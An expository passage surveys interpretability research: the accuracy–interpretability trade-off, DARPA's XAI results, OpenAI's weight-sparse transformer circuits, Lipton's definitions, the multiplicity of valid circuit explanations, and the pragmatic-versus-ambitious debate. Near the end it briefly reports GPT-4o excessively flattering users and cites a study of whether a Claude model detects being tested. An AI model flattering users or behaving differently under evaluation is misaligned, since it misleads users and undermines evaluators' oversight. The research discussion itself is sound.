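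*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which develops Rudin's argument, claims that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But it concedes that there is "almost always a tradeoff of accuracy with sparsity", particularly for extremely small models. Most people would call a very small model, such as a short list of rules, readable. The two statements are consistent only if larger models can also be interpretable, and whether they can depends on how understanding is tested.

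Besides any loss of accuracy, interpretable models can require more computing and expert knowledge, as Rudin acknowledges. Finding the best rule list is a hard search problem, although CORELS solved it for the Broward County data in under a minute. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task, which would provide the comparisons missing from the DARPA chart.

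### Images and language are harder

A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is bright" is useless for recognising dogs. AlexNet, which learned its own features, beat the runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet challenge by nearly ten percentage points. The older systems used hand-designed features and were not especially readable either, but the gap suggests how much accuracy a team could lose by insisting on features that people already understood.

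Although Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, she maintains that designers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. The bird results are consistent with this, but a concept bottleneck explains only the step from the concepts to the answer. The network that detects a yellow belly in the pixels is as opaque as before. A three-rule list has no opaque part, so it gives the user a more complete explanation than a concept bottleneck does, even when neither loses accuracy.

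Zachary Lipton, quoted in Nautilus, argued that one purpose of machine learning is to build models that use more features than a person could consciously take into account. If a task depends on thousands of weak clues, any explanation short enough to read must leave out most of them.

### What DARPA's programme found

Gunning's programme began work in 2017 and ran for four years. His slides describe three strategies for improving on the methods in the chart. Some teams would modify deep networks so that they learned explainable features, others would develop more structured models, and the rest would experiment on an opaque model to infer a readable one. An independent evaluator would score each system, along with existing methods, on its accuracy and on how well its explanations worked. The score for explanations would include whether users could predict what the system would do and whether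 they did their own tasks better. If everyone had worked on common problems, as Gunning intended, the results could have replaced the notional chart with one based on measurements.

In the end, the programme's managers decided it was more useful for the teams to explore different problems, so there was no common scale for comparing the methods. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a summary by Turek, the programme's later manager, still shows the trade-off as "notional".

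The managers concluded that explainability can sometimes improve performance. Turek's evidence is a technique called Guided Zoom, which raised accuracy on three collections of images of similar-looking things. It uses an explanation method to find the regions of a picture that led to a network's first guess, compares them with the evidence the network relied on in training, and corrects the guess if necessary.

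| | Birds | Dogs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 82.3% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| With Guided Zoom | 85.0% | 88.3% | 88.9% |

These gains are useful, but they don't contradict the supposed trade-off, because the network is no easier to understand and the explanation has become one more step in the calculation. The conventional network also processed the picture only once, so some of the improvement might come from the extra processing.

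The programme learned more about the people who use explanations. Its studies had about 12,700 participants, most of them working unsupervised online. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved participants' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were most useful when the system was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. In one study, radiologists who had seen examples chosen to explain an algorithm could predict its answers better than they could diagnose the patient's condition. A real version of the chart would need direct measurements of understanding like this one.

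### Measuring the trade-off in language models

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published a graph with measured quantities on both axes in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model, and they gradually reduced the number kept until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each unit then had only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many units.

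The researchers measured capability by how well a model predicted the next token. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task while every other unit stayed at its average activation. They considered a model more interpretable if its circuits had fewer connections.

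A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an equally capable dense model. When Gao and colleagues made a model sparser without changing its size, its circuits shrank but its predictions got worse, which is the trade-off Gunning had drawn by hand. But when they made the model larger and kept the same number of non-zero weights, its circuits shrank and its predictions improved.

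The main drawback of this trade-off is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as a dense model of comparable capability. If the dense model took a day to train, the sparse one would take between three months and almost three years on the same machines. Gao and colleagues think sparse models can be made more efficient, but are unlikely ever to match dense ones. They have also been unable to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The method is therefore too expensive for any company to use on the most capable language models.

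Researchers can explain simple behaviour in the small models unusually completely. The whole circuit for the quotation-mark task has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention layer later copies that record to the place where the quotation has to close.

A second circuit shows how such an account can predict a failure. To decide whether a list in the code should end with one bracket or two, the model gives every opening bracket a signal and averages it over all the preceding tokens. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the model chooses two brackets when the average exceeds 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly chooses two. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model chooses only one.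 Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit and then observed it in the complete model. Dense models of similar capability made it too, although nobody had traced their circuits.

Circuit size is an imperfect measure of how understandable a circuit is. Gao and colleagues examined by hand three circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

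To avoid the extra computing, they tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. Changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translating that change made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. If the method works for larger models, people could keep using the dense model and study its sparse partner. As with Frosst and Hinton's tree, though, the explanation would be only as good as the match between the two models.

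*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. The study tested one of OpenAI's sparse models, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense language model as a control. It found that many of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models. The study also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, so in a model where 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, almost all weights count as interpretable even if none of the non-zero ones can be explained. The share of non-zero weights that can be explained is therefore more informative.

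## What would count as understanding a network

Comparing accuracy with interpretability requires some measure of understanding. OpenAI's researchers counted the connections in a circuit, CORELS counted rules, and DARPA's programme tested whether people could predict a system's answers. These measures can give different results for the same model. In 2016 several researchers argued that "interpretability" referred to several different goals, and some doubted that anyone could reach the most ambitious of them.

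### What people want from an explanation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the word. His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, rather than that everyone shared an unwritten definition. He started from the reasons people give for wanting interpretations. Computing a model's test score takes only its predictions and the correct labels, so anyone who also asks for an explanation must want something the score doesn't measure.

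| Aim | What a good test score can leave out |
|---|---|
| Trust | A crime forecast may be accurate and still repeat racial bias in police records |
| Causality | A model may find that two things go together without showing that one causes the other |
| Transferability | People can raise their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits, which doesn't make them better able to repay |
| Informativeness | A doctor may learn more from similar past cases than from a bare diagnosis |
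| Fairness | Accuracy gives little assurance that a prediction of reoffending does not discriminate by race |

One explanation rarely serves all five aims. A list of similar patients may help a doctor, but it won't show whether the system would work in another hospital. Lipton added that if trust only means confidence that a model is accurate, a good enough test score should provide it and interpretability has no purpose. He also noted that almost no published method helped people contest a decision, although proposed European rules would have required that.

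### Transparent models and explained models

Lipton divided the methods into two groups, those that make a model transparent and those that explain it afterwards. He distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for example, whether it will provably settle on a single solution.

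Linear models usually have algorithmic transparency and deep networks don't, but a network can do better than a linear model on the other two counts. Suppose a linear model predicts diabetes from a million genetic measurements. A person doing one multiplication per second would need eleven and a half days to check one prediction. A network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has only 55 connections, so the same person could check it in about a minute. They might still not know what any hidden unit stands for, so being able to simulate a model is a weak form of understanding.

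The weights of a small linear model can mislead too. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may get a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model's inputs also include old age or other signs of vulnerability.

| | Vaccinated | Flu among vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Flu among unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 800 | 10% | 200 | 20% |
| Younger people | 200 | 2% | 800 | 4% |
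| Everyone | 1,000 | 8.4% | 1,000 | 7.2% |

The vaccine halves the risk of flu in both age groups, but a model that isn't given people's ages would learn that vaccinated people get more flu. Someone reading the model's one weight would understand the model perfectly and still draw the dangerous conclusion that the vaccine raises the risk of flu.

To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs that mean little to a reader, so engineers have to choose between a simple model and understandable inputs. This problem doesn't apply to very short models. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, for example, are easy to simulate, and each part has a plain meaning.

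The second group, post-hoc explanations, includes most of the tools borrowed from biology. Lipton pointed out that people explain their own decisions only in this way, since nobody can inspect how a colleague reached one. People's stated reasons can also be false. He cited reports that appeals to "leadership" in college admissions often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and warned that a program designed to produce satisfying explanations might mislead in the same way. He did not reject such explanations, but wanted each paper to state its aim and show that the explanation achieves it.

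### Trusting what works

A year earlier, Lipton had made a more provocative case in a KDnuggets blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015). He argued that people sometimes build a model precisely because a problem has no simple solution, so it may be unreasonable to expect a short summary of what the model does. According to Nautilus, he suggested that researchers with enormous datasets could instead "place faith in empirical success".

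He gave fuller reasons in another essay, *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism*, published by KDnuggets. It concerns mathematical guarantees rather than explanations, but the reasoning is similar. A guarantee may promise only the best model from a weak class, or may cover a worst case that never occurs. With a large labelled dataset, engineers can measure how well a model does in typical cases. *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further, claiming in its subtitle that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interaction with the black box is both.

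Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave Nautilus two reasons for wanting more than test results. Engineers usually understand a machine's parts before assembling them, so they can adjust a part that doesn't suit its surroundings, but a network that makes many decisions in a row can't efficiently learn which of them caused a failure. Arora was also concerned about moving a system to a new setting, and said a program trained on formal text such as Wikipedia could fail completely on Twitter.

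Test results give the best evidence about conditions like those of the test, but Arora's point is about other conditions. The newsgroup classifier described earlier clearly supports him, since it did far worse on new web pages than on its test set. His own example is less convincing now. Today's language models handle informal writing largely because developers trained them on far more varied text, which didn't require anyone to understand the models' parts.

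### A panel on simplicity

Lipton presented his paper at a workshop on human interpretability at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) place the workshop in New York on 23 June and list Rich Caruana, who had led the pneumonia work, among the invited speakers. At the close, some of the presenters formed a panel to define "interpretability" and, Nautilus reported, gave as many answers as there were panellists. They then seemed to agree that an interpretable model had to be simple, but disagreed about whether the simplest model was the one with the fewest features, the one that made the sharpest distinctions or the smallest program.

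These criteria can conflict. A one-line program can describe a lamp that is lit whenever an odd number of 30 switches are on, but the rule uses 30 features, one per switch, and a decision tree that checks one switch at a time would need more than a billion endpoints. A lamp that is lit on 200 arbitrary dates depends on only one feature, the date, but a program describing it has to list all 200.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, thought "understanding" might be a cluster concept, one with many partly distinct definitions. He suggested that understanding might come to this field as it did to evolutionary biology, rather than as it did to physics with Newton's laws. Bornstein took this to mean that interpretability could emerge piecemeal, as a collection of well-studied examples whose explanations depend on context.

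Much of the later work fits that description. Researchers have explained a bed channel, a circuit for closing quotation marks and the steps a model takes to get from Dallas to Austin, but they can't derive any of these from a general law. Evolutionary biology does have a general theory, natural selection, which explains why animals have adaptations but not which ones a given animal will have. A theory of neural networks could be equally general, and researchers would still have to examine every network.

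### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human can understand, and accepts that this leaves "explanation" undefined. It argues that people need explanations when the statement of a problem is incomplete. Making a self-driving car safe is such a problem, because nobody can list every situation in which the car might fail. An estimate of a missile's position can be uncertain without the problem being incomplete, because the uncertainty can be expressed mathematically. A program that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation because its mistakes do little harm.

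They then described three levels of evaluation.

| Level | Who takes part | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real job or part of it | Do doctors diagnose patients better with the explanation? |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people, on a simplified task | Given an input and an explanation, can people predict the model's output, or say what would change it? |
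| Functionally grounded | Nobody | How many weights does the model have that are not zero? |

The last level requires the fewest resources, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for measures that experiments with people have already supported. OpenAI's count of connections belongs to this level, and it had little such support beyond three circuits that researchers examined by hand. The experiments in which people used synthetic images to predict a channel's response were human-grounded. Success at one level may not carry over to another. In DARPA's programme, radiologists who had seen explanatory examples were better at predicting the algorithm's output than at diagnosing the patient.

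Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to connect the levels with a large table of real tasks and methods, in which each entry would record how well a method helped people with a task. Patterns in the table could show which properties of an explanation matter for which tasks. They admitted that the table would be expensive to build, since every entry requires its own experiment.

Their proposals did not produce an agreed definition. Three years later, a survey by Christoph Molnar and two colleagues in Munich, also called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, still listed the lack of one as a challenge. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, from the same year, mostly set definitions aside and focused on how to do good experiments.

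### Many explanations for one network

Rudin's objection is harder to answer with better definitions. She asked in 2016 whether researchers simply pick the explanation they want when many fit a complex model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues in Grenoble checked how many explanations fit networks so small that a program could examine nearly all the candidate explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to decide whether two inputs differ, the same task as the two-pixel network in the section on probes.

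An even smaller, invented network shows how one set of activations can support two explanations. Its output is three times unit A's activation minus four times unit B's, and an output above 0.5 means "yes, they differ".

| Pixels | Unit A: x₁ + x₂ | Unit B: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One bright | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both bright | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Two researchers could explain the network differently, and both explanations would fit every row of the table. One might say that A detects "at least one bright pixel" (any value above 0.5) and B detects "both bright" (any value above 1), so the network answers yes when A is on and B is off. The other could set the thresholds differently, so that A means "both bright" and B means "at least one", and the network answers yes when B is on and A is off.

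Activation patching can distinguish the two accounts. If we show the network two dark pixels but set A to 2, the value it has for two bright ones, the output jumps to 6, a clear yes. The first account predicts this because A is now on and B is off, while the second predicts no and is therefore wrong.

Méloux and colleagues found that tests of this kind did not single out one explanation in their network. They first searched for circuits that still answered perfectly with the rest of the network removed, then looked for ways to read each unit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations. They also tried starting with two possible algorithms and looking for units that matched either algorithm's steps, even when they swapped in activations from other inputs. This stricter test still left 159 perfect matches,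 including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the circuit search and from 8 to about 3,700 with the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm search, and none did in the circuit search. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

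The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. Several circuits may also work because the network contains spare routes to the answer. But the two algorithms are different accounts of what the network computes, and both passed the strictest test, so Rudin's worry was justified for these networks.

It is less clear how much this matters. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also consider accepting more than one explanation, as physicists do when they use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may be content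 with either of two such explanations, but a defendant may not be if one account of a risk score uses race and the other doesn't. The experiments also don't settle what happens in language models, which are vastly larger and do many more things, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should demonstrate it.

Some philosophers of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a network, are more confident that there is something definite to find. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so the fit between an explanation and its model is well defined. Several explanations could still tie for the best fit.

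### Whether to aim for full understanding

By 2025 the dispute had moved from definitions to research plans. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but in an 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin recorded that July, he said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic prospect of understanding enough of the mess inside a model to give robust guarantees of safety. His more modest aim was for researchers to do "model biology" on systems that behave worryingly and report whether there is cause for concern.

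His team adopted this policy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, testable stand-ins for those problems. Under this policy, researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or training a probe, and design new ones only when those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model could detect that it was being tested. In that study, adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

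Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the sparse models described in the last section, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares experiments on behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values, which gives a scattered and possibly misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. He also expects future systems to look very different from today's, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

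As evidence of progress, Gao cites a 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour that involved more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. The comparison favours his team, as he partly concedes, because they trained new models to be easy to explain while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Next, he hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, but he admits that full understanding might not be possible.

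A reply posted under the essay says it isn't. A person can't hold all the detail in a large model, and looking up only the relevant detail doesn't solve the problem, because hidden structure elsewhere in the model could make any answer wrong. Self-repair, in which other units take over from a silenced one, makes this a problem in practice too. The writer still wants most of the ambitious projects to continue, and objects mainly to promising something that is probably impossible.

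*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the pragmatic approach because, when interpretability methods are compared with simpler ones on a practical score, the work that scores well survives whether or not it produced understanding. Sparse autoencoders scored worse than linear probes in one such comparison, but they may still be useful for discovery.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that "AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists." But he concedes that he has no success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without examining any circuit. If Potts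 had to judge the risk of releasing a model, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, regardless of how much of a model researchers hope to explain. The bracket-counting circuit met the last requirement when OpenAI's researchers used it to predict that the model would fail on long lists. A successful prediction doesn't rule out other explanations that lead to the same prediction. Gao writes that every existing method still scores zero on the strongest measures devised for understanding on a larger scale.
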